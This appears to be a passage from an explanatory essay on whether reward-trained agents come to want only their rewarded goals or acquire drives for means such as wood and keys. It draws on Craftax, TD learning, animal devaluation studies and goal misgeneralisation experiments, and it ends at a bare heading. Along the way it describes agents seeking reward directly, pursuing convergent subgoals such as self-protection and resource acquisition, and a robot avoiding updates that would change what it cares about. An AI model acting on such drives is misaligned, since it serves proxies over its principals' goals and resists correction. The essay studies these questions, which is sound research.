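# Do agents trained on reward for concrete goals become single-minded optimisers or develop drives for useful subgoals?

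## Two pictures of what a reward-trained agent wants

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a program scores its behaviour with a number called the *reward*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Designers choose the reward, and training produces a network that scores well on it. Two networks that score equally well can still steer towards different things once the situation changes.

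In this section, an agent wants something if its policy steers towards that thing across a range of situations, whether or not the agent has feelings. When designers reward an agent for a list of concrete objectives, it may come to want only those objectives and treat everything else as a means. Or it may come to want the things that usually helped, such as food and tools, whether or not they help now.

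### An agent in Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-dimensional survival game of the same name, in the style of Minecraft, for testing learning algorithms. Each episode, or single play-through, drops the agent into a newly generated world of nine floors, with grassland on top and dungeons below. The survival rules come from an earlier game, Crafter, introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021). Food, water and rest run down over time. When any of these reaches zero, the character starts to lose health, and when health reaches zero, the episode ends.

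The reward comes mainly from achievements such as collecting wood, placing a table, making a pickaxe, mining iron and entering the dungeon. Each achievement gives reward only the first time the agent completes it in an episode. Basic achievements are worth 1 and harder ones 3, 5 or 8, for a maximum of 226. The text of the Craftax paper gives the number of achievements as 65, but its full list has 67, and the total of 226 includes all 67. The agent also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point of damage.

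Many achievements depend on others. Hafner explains that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which in turn requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace needs stone, and mining stone needs a wooden pickaxe. An agent that gets this far must collect wood and stone many times, although only the first piece of each earns a reward. Eating a cow is also an achievement, and it earns a reward of 1 the first time. After that, eating a cow is useful only for preventing hunger and protecting health. The behaviour to watch is therefore how the agent treats cows and logs after the first of each, when they no longer count as achievements.

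Now imagine two agents that both do well at this game.

The first agent chooses which unfinished achievement to pursue next, then works backwards to what it needs. It collects three logs because the next tool requires three. It eats because it would otherwise starve before reaching the iron. If it is well fed and doesn't expect to get hungry later, it ignores a passing cow. Such an agent is a *single-minded optimiser*, or consequentialist, because it chooses all its actions by their expected effect on one current objective. The achievement is its *terminal goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, and collecting logs is an *instrumental subgoal*, which it pursues because the logs help it reach another goal.

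The second agent has no such calculation at the centre. Training has left it with a set of *drives*, learned tendencies to seek a kind of thing even where that thing no longer serves the rewarded goal. It goes for food, picks up wood and ore, upgrades its tools when it stands near a table, and heads for unexplored ground. In an ordinary Craftax world an agent with these tastes ends up completing much of the list. (Designers sometimes add a bonus for novelty to the reward on purpose. Matthews and colleagues tried three such bonuses, and none of them raised the score. The drives at issue here would arise from the achievement rewards alone.)

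One more term helps to keep the two apart. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. For a policy $\pi$ and a situation $s$, the quantity it estimates is usually

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Craftax experiments used 0.99. Suppose the agent picks up the last log it needs for a tool worth 1, and the table is 20 steps away. The log earns no reward. But the situation with the log in hand has a value of about $0.99^{20}$, or 0.82, from the tool alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, draw the line in these terms: reward expresses what is an end in itself, and value also takes in what is good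 as a means. Both of the imagined agents may carry a value estimate that rises when they pick up wood. The difference lies in what happens to the behaviour when the tool is out of the question and the true value of the log falls to nothing.

### Why gathering proves nothing

During training, both agents gather food and tools. This is useful in every world the game generates, since food keeps the character alive and wood can be made into pickaxes. It is already clear from the rules that chopping trees leads to reward, so a researcher learns nothing new by watching the agent do it.

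*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze game in which only opening chests earns reward, and opening a chest requires a key. It compares the true goal, opening chests, with a *proxy*, a goal that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. Here the proxy counts keys as well as chests. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are "approximately non-distinguishing" because an agent that values keys for themselves still opens the chests in the end. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing because that agent makes long detours for keys. Even on the first kind of level, it collects keys a little earlier than is best, which can lower its score slightly, so training can still push weakly against valuing keys.

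Even behaviour that looks calculated can be consistent with both pictures. Matthews and colleagues found that as Craftax training went on, the stronger agents defeated zombies less often. Zombies live on the surface and the larger rewards are underground, so the agents could have been weighing one achievement against another. But training ran for a billion steps, which could equally have weakened a drive to fight and strengthened a drive to use ladders.

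### Four tests

To tell the two pictures apart, an experimenter has to break the link between the means and the goal. The table lists four fairly natural ways to do this, each with a Craftax version and what both pictures predict in their pure form.

| Test | Change to the game | Single-minded optimiser | Agent with drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | Far more wood lies about than the remaining achievements can use | Takes what it needs, perhaps with a margin for accidents, and leaves | Keeps collecting, possibly up to the game's limit of 99 |
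| Removal | Wood no longer makes anything, and the agent has had a chance to find this out | Stops collecting wood | Goes on collecting it |
| Conflict | Trees lie one way and the last diamond the other, with time for only one | Goes to the diamond | Goes to the trees, or makes a detour |
| Retargeting | The objective becomes something that needs no wood | Drops wood at once and plans for the new objective | Carries the taste for wood into the new task |

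*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an example of the surplus test. Agents trained where chests outnumbered keys were then placed where keys outnumbered chests, and they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Hoarding is harder to interpret in Craftax, because a spare log can usually be made into a table or arrows, and an optimiser that is unsure of the future will sensibly stock up. It counts as evidence for a drive only when more of the item cannot help, for instance in the last few steps before the time limit. A lack of hoarding does not rule out a drive, because some drives switch off when satisfied, as hunger does. An agent with such a drive will ignore cows after a meal, just as an optimiser would.

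Removal avoids this problem, since a hungry agent can be observed in a version of the game where hunger does no harm. Its weakness is that the result depends on what the agent believes. An optimiser that has not noticed the rule change will keep collecting wood because it still believes wood is useful. The test is therefore whether the agent keeps collecting wood after ample evidence that doing so is pointless.

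*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model that moved through small mazes by text. In one maze a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model solved it every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the wasted ones went towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The test demonstrates the method cleanly, but it is weaker evidence about drives that come from reward, because the researchers prompted an existing model and did not train it on the mazes. The model may have gone for the key because keys usually matter in the text it learned from.

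Conflict is perhaps the most informative of the four, because the agent cannot act in a way that fits both pictures. It also lets us measure how many steps out of its way the agent will go for one log. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a survey of what goals future AI systems might have, describes a simple case. A small network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network walked past it to the top-right corner. The test works the same way here, although the corner is a place rather than a tool.

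Retargeting is the hardest test to run, because the experimenter needs a way to give the agent a new objective. The standard Craftax agent has no input for one. Its objective, if it has one at all, is somewhere in its weights, so the experimenter must either train it further or edit the network, which has worked only in part. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more suitable Craftax agent. It receives a goal at the start of each episode, earns 1 for achieving that goal and nothing for anything else, and can hand control for 32 steps to the behaviour it has already learned for another goal. An experimenter could assign it a goal that needs no wood and count how much wood it collects. A good result would not carry over to the standard agent, though, because an agent whose goal changes between episodes is trained very differently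 from one that always faces the same list.

Psychologists who study animal learning have long asked whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or out of habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives the two usual criteria for a goal-directed action, which are that the animal knows what the action leads to and that it wants that outcome at the moment of choice. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes an experiment for each criterion. In *contingency degradation*, which is close to the removal test, the food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that tracks consequences presses less. In *devaluation*, which is similar to retargeting, the animal eats its fill of one food before the test, so that the outcome loses its appeal.

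*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that in animal experiments, goal-directed actions look like habits when the experimenter devalues the outcome too weakly. Similarly, a Craftax experimenter who leaves wood slightly useful could mistake goal-directed wood collection for a drive to collect wood.

### How an agent is organised, and what it is aimed at

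The two pictures differ in both the agent's *organisation* and its *aim*, which discussions of the subject often conflate. Organisation is how the agent gets from what it observes to what it does. The agent may search for actions that serve one objective, have several drives that compete for control, or have little more than reflexes, such as chopping when there is a tree in front of it and no wood in its inventory, with no estimate of the consequences. Aim is what the behaviour as a whole is directed at, which could be the goal the agent's designers rewarded, a proxy for that goal, or the reward itself.

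An agent's organisation and aim can vary separately. An agent could plan skilfully and single-mindedly to collect as much iron as possible. Its organisation would fit the first picture, but its aim would be a proxy, and the surplus test could not distinguish it from an agent with a drive for iron. The difference would show in its other behaviour. It would stop eating once eating no longer led to more iron, whereas an agent with several drives would keep eating because it also likes food. Conversely, an agent could consist of 67 small drives, one per achievement, each of which shuts off permanently once its achievement is done. This agent would have no central planner, but its aim would match the reward list almost perfectly. Surplus and conflict therefore mostly reveal aim. Retargeting reveals more about organisation because, unlike a bundle of reflexes, a planner can apply all its skill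 to a new objective.

The third possible aim is the reward itself, and pursuing it is called *reward-seeking*. Kokotajlo distinguishes agents that try to get a high score from agents that do whatever would score highly if someone were scoring. If a Craftax agent of the first kind had a button that added to its score, it would press the button and ignore the trees. A Craftax network probably has no concept of a score, but language models have learned about training and rewards from text, and there is evidence on whether some current models pursue reward.

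Mixtures are also possible, and may be the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo describes *weighted compromises*, in which an agent always trades two goals off against each other, and *if-else compromises*, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. An agent that accepts a ten-step detour for wood on its way to a diamond, but not a fifty-step one, has made a weighted compromise. One that stops to eat whenever food runs low, and otherwise works through the list, has made an if-else compromise. An agent can also plan ahead competently but score each plan partly by how much food and ore it brings in, so that its planning serves its drives. Kokotajlo and two other forecasters each guessed how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI system of 2027. For proxies and convergent goals they gave 50%, 80% and 50%; for reinforcement 50%, 5% and 20%;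 and for if-else mixtures 80%, 90% and 80%. They call these rough guesses, and they disagreed most about reinforcement.

### Subgoals that help with almost anything

Food, tools and knowledge of the map are obvious candidates for drives because they help with so many achievements. Steve Omohundro (2008) made a more general form of this point before the experiments, arguing in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that some subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Such subgoals are *convergent subgoals*. Despite the name, Omohundro's "drives" are conclusions that a capable planner reaches about what will serve its goal, so they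 belong to the first picture. In the second picture, an agent might also pursue convergent subgoals for their own sake. Kokotajlo suggests that curiosity, a taste for accumulating resources and something like boredom could all arise this way. He also notes a counterargument, that convergent subgoals are a rather specific class among all the proxies that training could pick out.

### Why the answer matters

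Agents meet situations unlike those in training, and there the two pictures lead to different predictions. We can predict a single-minded optimiser's behaviour by working out what would best serve its objective, which may include methods nobody saw in training. It seeks resources for as long as they help, which may be indefinitely if the objective is open-ended. To predict the behaviour of an agent with many drives, we look at what earned reward in the past. Such an agent may go on accumulating resources after the job is done, and a new instruction may redirect only part of what it does, but its habits are probably easier to learn from its record.

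Even a slight preference for the means to a goal can make an agent fail badly at the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a toy world with three states: a waiting state with reward 0, an instrumental state with reward −1, and a terminal goal that gives a large reward $M$ and then sends the agent back to wait. Suppose $M$ is 100 and the wait lasts about 100 steps. A full round trip then takes about 102 steps and yields 99, or nearly 1 per step. Now suppose the agent optimises a slightly wrong reward that gives $M/20$, here 5, for being in the instrumental state. The round trip still yields about 1 per step, but staying in the instrumental state yields 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this world. Their theorem concerns reward functions that people have specified wrongly, and it assumes an agent that optimises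 perfectly. But a planner that had learned the same preference in training would make the same choice.

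## How learning from reward attaches value to the means

Some learning algorithms store value estimates and use them to choose actions, while others store only tendencies to take certain actions. In both cases, what the agent has stored can remain after the reason it was useful is gone, and how long it remains depends on the algorithm.

### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, is a standard way to learn a value function from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call it the idea most central and novel to the subject. It goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation (Sutton, 1988).

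The agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ for each situation $s$. After one step it has received a reward $r$ and reached a new situation $s'$. It can now make a better-informed estimate of what $s$ was worth, which is $r + \gamma V(s')$. The gap between the new estimate and the old one is the *TD error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

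$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\alpha$, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a simplified survival game has a single path: start, wood, table, pickaxe, iron, diamond. Reaching the diamond gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and no other step gives a reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, and all value estimates start at 0. On the first pass, nothing changes until the agent steps from iron to diamond. The error there is 1, so the value of having iron rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the step from pickaxe to iron produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, although the agent receives no reward at that step. The value of the pickaxe rises to 0.225. The table first gains value on the third pass and wood on the fourth.

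After many passes, the estimates settle at 1 for having iron, 0.9 for the pickaxe, 0.81 for the table and 0.729 for wood. These are accurate forecasts of the discounted reward. From wood, for example, the reward arrives on the fourth step, so its discounted value is $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

A situation can gain value even if the agent has never received a reward after visiting it. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight short episodes. One begins in situation A, moves to B and ends with no reward. The other seven begin in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B therefore has a value of 0.75, because six of the eight episodes that pass through it end in reward. TD learning, run repeatedly over these episodes, also gives A a value of 0.75, because A leads to B. Averaging the rewards that followed A would give 0. If the future depends only on the present situation, 0.75 is the better forecast.

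Psychologists know a similar effect as *secondary reinforcement*, in which a signal that predicts food becomes rewarding itself. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found what may be its mechanism in monkeys that pressed a lever for apple juice when a light came on. At first, many of the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. With training, they fired at the light instead, and when the experimenters added an earlier light, the neurons fired at that. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than normal at the moment it was due. Sutton and Barto show that the TD error behaves the same way. The match is imperfect, because when juice arrives early, the error in the simplest TD model still dips at the usual time, but the neurons' activity does not.

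### When the diamond stops paying

Now suppose that diamonds become worthless and the agent keeps walking the same path, updating as it goes. Its estimates change as follows.

| | Wood | Table | Pickaxe | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one pass | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After two passes | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After three passes | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
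| After four passes | 0.683 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 |

After reaching a worthless diamond once, the agent still values the pickaxe at 0.9. The value of wood begins to fall only on the fourth pass, after the agent has reached three worthless diamonds. The fall in value moves back one step per pass, just as the earlier rise did, so the means furthest from the goal keep their value longest.

Much of this delay occurs because the agent learns each estimate from another estimate. A *Monte Carlo* method instead waits until the episode ends, then moves every estimate towards the reward that followed. With the same learning rate, one worthless diamond would halve all the values at once, leaving the pickaxe at 0.45 and wood at about 0.36. Many practical algorithms fall between these two approaches.

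TD learning and Monte Carlo methods are both *model-free*, meaning the agent acts on stored estimates of what has led to reward. A *model-based* agent instead predicts where its actions will lead and compares the results. If such an agent knows that the diamond is worthless and that the pickaxe serves no other purpose, it stops seeking the pickaxe without having to walk the path again.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between model-based and model-free learning with a rat in a maze. Two turns lead to one of four boxes, with rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3. The rat has learned to go left and then right, to the box with a reward of 4. An experimenter then puts the rat directly into that box, where it finds a reward of only 1. A model-based rat combines this with its map of the maze and turns right twice on its next run, to reach the reward of 3. A model-free rat still goes left first, because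 its stored values for the turns have not changed. It has to make the turns again, perhaps many times, before those values fall.

On this account, a TD learner's attachment to wood is only a delay in updating its values, and it disappears with enough experience as long as the agent keeps learning. But researchers usually test a trained network with its weights fixed, so the stored values no longer update. The agent could reach a thousand worthless diamonds and still estimate the value of wood at 0.729, unless the network can account for what it has seen in some other way.

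### Learning actions without learning values

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, called REINFORCE, changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action $a_t$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that came after it. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. If an episode ends with a diamond, the update strengthens every action along the way, including chopping the tree. Nothing in this rule requires the network to store a value for wood.

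Such an agent may still be slow to stop collecting wood. Once diamonds no longer give reward, $G_t$ is 0, so the update is 0 too. The agent keeps chopping trees until some other reward or penalty changes its policy. In the removal test, it would look like an agent with a strong drive for wood, although it places no value on wood.

Most current versions avoid this problem by subtracting a *baseline*, usually a learned value estimate. On the first pass after the change, the estimate at the start is about 0.656 and the agent gets 0. The difference is negative, so the update makes chopping less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, works roughly like this. It trains a policy, often called the *actor*, and a value function, called the *critic*. The critic helps train the actor but isn't used to choose actions, so deleting it after training wouldn't change how the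 agent plays. A high value for wood in the critic therefore isn't enough to show that the agent wants wood.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Based on how these updates work, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's thinking but does not automatically become what the agent thinks about or pursues. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward.

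Suppose a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. As the robot works, its network is probably processing facts about rubbish, bins and how to grip things, and the reward strengthens the behaviour that this processing produces. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason for it to grab the button, since training has never strengthened decisions aimed at pressing it. The robot may even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting change could make it care less about rubbish.

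Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't especially favour agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training for reward also trains the agent to reach red objects. Theorems proving that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward don't show that real agents will do so, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent can do. A person whose brain met the theorems' conditions would have to cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough.

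The reply about selection also applies to means. Every successful episode in the chain includes chopping wood, so training strengthens chopping as well as finding diamonds. If Turner is right, the agent's goal need not be reward and could be anything that regularly came with it, including wood. In November 2022 Turner replaced the claim that policy-gradient updates reinforce whatever computations came before the reward with a narrower one, that they make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Many different motives could produce the same action, so the mathematics does not determine which goal the agent learns.

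In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave probably the strongest reply. He argued that a system that understands the world well can choose the actions it expects to be rewarded, and that this will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour this approach over time. Lukas Finnveden added that the two policies lead to different actions whenever the reward is slightly wrong. An AI trained on human ratings can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, answered that other features of training, such as a preference for simpler networks, could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

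Wei Dai described one way an agent could come to seek reward. If the agent can observe its own reward, it may notice it, become curious and consider trying to increase it. Training would then favour small changes that make the agent more willing to do so. Quintin Pope objected that training cannot strengthen a choice the agent has never tried. Richard Ngo questioned the distinction between wanting reward as a means and wanting it for its own sake, which is not clear-cut in people. He argued that if everyone agrees reward will become a strong instrumental value, it could plausibly become a terminal one too. The same argument could be made about other means to a goal, such as wood.

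Turner's position looks stronger for an agent in Craftax. A short program awards the achievements without mistakes, and the agent cannot interfere with it, so modelling the score has no advantage over pursuing the achievements. The replies are more convincing when the grader makes mistakes and the agent understands how grading works.

### Desires in an agent that plans

A planner that knows the diamond is worthless drops the pickaxe at once only if it can look all the way ahead to the diamond. In a large world it usually can't, so it looks a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to judge the situation it would reach. Suppose the agent in the chain stands at the start and looks two steps ahead, to the table. It values this plan at $0.9^2 \times 0.81$, or about 0.656, just as it did when diamonds gave reward. The planning is sound, but it relies on an out-of-date value for the table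 because the diamond is more than two steps ahead.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) bases an account of desire on agents of this type, which learn a model of the world and a value function defined over the concepts in that model. Such an agent cannot check an imagined plan against the true reward function, because it only sees rewards for things that have happened. Byrnes describes the whole system as an agent with desires and a small demon that edits them. When the agent expects 10 points from an outcome and gets −5, the demon reduces the agent's desire for that outcome. The agent plans to get what it desires, which need not be the reward itself.

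The demon, which stands for the learning algorithm, doesn't understand the world and relies on crude rules, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about when the surprise comes. Byrnes points out that this favours some desires over others. Credit tends to go to things that come slightly before the reward, and perhaps to things that are easy to recognise from the senses. It also goes to whatever predicted the reward first, a rule Byrnes calls "finders keepers". For example, a child learns that eating sweets predicts a pleasant reward, and comes to desire sweets. Years later the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward equally well. By then the reward is no longer a surprise, so the algorithm has stopped changing values and no new desire forms.

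This favours means in some respects, because wood and tools are easy to see and come before the reward. In TD learning, though, value spreads backwards from the diamond, so the diamond would have the advantage of being found first. Once each step on the path has its correct value, the prediction errors vanish and all the values stay in place. Further training could also fit the agent's desires to accidental features of the reward.

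The agent's desires can also change as it thinks. Byrnes notes that it can imagine carrying out a plan, find that its values disagree with the rewards it predicts, and change one to match the other. An agent that did this along the chain would lower the value it places on wood without acting. But it has to think about that path first, and Byrnes expects any agent in a complicated world to be left with inconsistent desires. Whether it finds a plan attractive may depend on how it thinks about the plan.

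Byrnes also describes a two-layer version, which he believes animals use. Learned predictors estimate facts about a plan, such as whether it will lead to a lot of eating. A simpler, built-in part of the brain then turns these estimates into desire, making food more appealing when the animal is hungry and less appealing when it is full. Such an agent can adjust when its needs change, without new trial and error.

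### Rats, levers and devalued food

The devaluation test can separate model-free from model-based control in animals. Sutton and Barto describe an influential version, published in 1981, in which Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and let the rats eat pellets freely. After 15 minutes, they injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third of these sessions, the injected rats ate no pellets. A day later the lever was back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

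The injected rats pressed much less than the others from the start of this test, even though they had never pressed the lever and then felt sick. A simple model-free learner would have pressed as before, because nothing had changed its stored value for pressing. The rats seem to have combined the facts that the lever brings pellets and that pellets make them ill. Sutton and Barto add that psychologists widely, though not universally, accept this explanation.

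Adams (1982) then tested whether longer training would turn goal-directed pressing into a habit. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses and another made 500. After he devalued the pellets in the same way, the rats with less training pressed far less often, but the overtrained rats pressed about as much as before, or even a little more. In control groups, the amount of training alone did not significantly affect how often the rats pressed.

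Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain has two systems, a model-based one that plans and a model-free one that relies on stored values, and that it follows whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning is more reliable early on because it links together short predictions that an animal can learn quickly. Later the stored values become accurate, while planning still suffers from errors in the model and from the shortcuts that make it feasible. This would explain why control shifts towards habit with experience.

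The shift does not always happen. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* compared five rats that worked for sugar solution with five that worked for grain pellets. The two groups performed similarly in training, but only the rats working for sugar became insensitive when the researchers devalued the reward by letting them eat their fill, and five rats per group is a small sample. The order can also be reversed. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a kind of learning that begins insensitive to devaluation. The arrangement of the task may matter as well. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had learned to press two levers for two different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less, even without food deliveries to guide them, and so did rats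 previously exposed to cocaine.

The overtrained rats may have learned to press whenever a lever was present, just as the REINFORCE agent keeps chopping trees without placing any value on wood. Their behaviour therefore does not show that animals come to want the means for its own sake.

*Sign-tracking*, in which an animal becomes attracted to an object that predicts food, is better evidence for a drive. In the usual experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds and food then arrives in a tray. Some rats go to the tray when they see the lever, but others approach the lever, sniff it and chew it, even though touching it has no effect on whether food arrives.

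In Williams and Williams (1969), a key lit up before food arrived, but if a pigeon pecked the key, no food came on that trial. The pigeons kept pecking and lost food as a result. Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw (2006), whose work Sutton and Barto summarise, later modelled situations in which a learned response to a signal interferes with the action that earns the reward. The value the pigeons had learned to attach to the key may not fully explain the pecking, since pigeons peck at food by instinct and the light may have triggered that response. The result shows that reward learning can make a means attractive to an animal, but it is weaker evidence about networks such as a Craftax agent, which has no inborn responses.

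### From a learned value to a drive

An agent can place a high value on wood without having a drive for it, because the value belongs to a whole situation, including what the agent already has and what it still has to do. In the chain, a first pickaxe is worth 0.9, but a second one adds nothing. If the agent has learned both facts, it will make only one pickaxe. It values a pickaxe only when it is useful, as a single-minded optimiser would.

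This objection is sound for an agent that keeps a separate, accurate value for every situation. A neural network can't do that, because a game like Craftax has far too many situations. It has to estimate the value of a new situation from its similarity to others. A simple case is an estimate that multiplies each feature $x$ of the situation by a weight $w$ and adds up the results. The TD update for each weight becomes

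$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,x$$

so whatever features are present when a surprise comes receive the credit for it.

Suppose one feature is the number of pickaxes the agent holds, and the agent never held more than one in training. A weight of 0.9 fits the training data, but with two pickaxes the estimate becomes 1.8. If the feature is instead whether the agent holds any pickaxe, the same weight fits the data equally well, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate for two pickaxes therefore depends on which features the network has learned to use.

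A wrong estimate can also affect behaviour. When the agent that counts pickaxes makes its second one, the TD error is 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.9, or 0.72. During training, this positive error makes the actor more likely to craft a spare pickaxe. The mistake doesn't last, because the agent gains nothing from the spare and its estimate falls. After training, an actor-critic agent doesn't use the critic, so the wrong estimate has no effect, but an agent that uses estimated values to choose actions or judge its plans would keep making pickaxes.

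Drives are therefore most likely where training offered little variety. A Craftax agent has often carried more wood than it needed, so it has had many chances to learn that a thirtieth log is worth little. It has much less experience of situations where it has already completed every achievement that needs wood. Similarly, the maze agents that collected surplus keys had rarely encountered situations in training where a key was useless.

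### Model-free training can produce model-based behaviour

So far, the algorithm that trained the agent has also described how the agent acts, but the two can differ when the network is large enough. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free actor-critic method to train a recurrent network, which has a memory of recent events. They then fixed its weights and tested it on the *two-step task*, which psychologists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based choices.

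In this task the agent chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to place X and occasionally to place Y, while B usually leads to Y and occasionally to X. One place gives a reward more often than the other, and which place is better changes from time to time. Suppose the agent chooses A, happens to land in Y and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based agent is more likely to switch to B, because Y now looks promising and B usually leads there.

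The trained network showed the model-based pattern. Its weights were fixed, so it must have been adjusting through its memory of earlier choices and rewards. A model-free algorithm had therefore produced a network that adapts to changes in reward without further training. In principle, a network like this could stop collecting wood within a single episode if diamonds became worthless.

The choices do not prove that the network predicts where each option leads, since a learned rule such as "switch after a reward in an unexpected place" would produce much the same pattern. Later work on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing game, looks for planning inside the network. The training also limits the result, because the rewarding place kept changing and a network could score well only by keeping track of it. If diamonds had always given a reward of 1, training would have given an agent no incentive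 to learn that they might stop.

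## When training cannot separate a means from the goal

Training rewards or penalises only what an agent does. If collecting keys and opening chests always go together in the training levels, an agent that wants keys earns the same reward as one that wants chests. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trace the problem to *underspecification*, meaning that many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but can behave differently in a new situation. The setting that training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and also on *inductive biases*, the tendency of a given kind of network and learning algorithm to pick up some patterns more easily than others.

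*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one that earned reward. It can happen even when the designers chose the right reward. An agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly on the reward that trained it, whereas an agent trained on a faulty reward might do something unintended and still score well.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments on the subject in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They name two conditions that must hold for an agent to pursue a proxy instead of the goal. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy that is correlated with the reward in training but not later. Even then, the agent may not adopt the proxy. That depends on whether the proxy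 is easier to learn than the goal, either because it is simpler to recognise or because the agent encounters it more often.

Keys meet both conditions because they are visible objects that the agent reaches before the chests. They can also give an actor-critic agent quicker feedback. Once the critic has learned that holding a key is worth most of a chest's reward, picking one up sooner than expected produces a positive TD error, which the actor can learn from before any chest opens.

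### Keys and chests

The experiment most relevant to the question uses a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019 and Langosco and colleagues built. Only opening chests earns reward, as in the later version described above. Opening a chest uses up one key, so with $K$ keys and $C$ chests within reach, the agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. A crude rule like "fetch any key in sight, otherwise go to a chest" would have done well in all of them. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

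Besides going after all the surplus keys, some agents occasionally headed for the pictures in the top right corner of the screen that show which keys the agent is holding. They spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

How much reward an agent loses by collecting extra keys depends on the discount factor, which was 0.999 in this experiment. If an agent spends 30 steps on useless keys before opening its chests, each chest is worth $0.999^{30}$, or about 97%, of what it would have been. The agents that chased the pictures lost more because they left chests unopened. Average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the difference doesn't measure the loss exactly, since the two kinds of maze may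 not offer the same maximum reward.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

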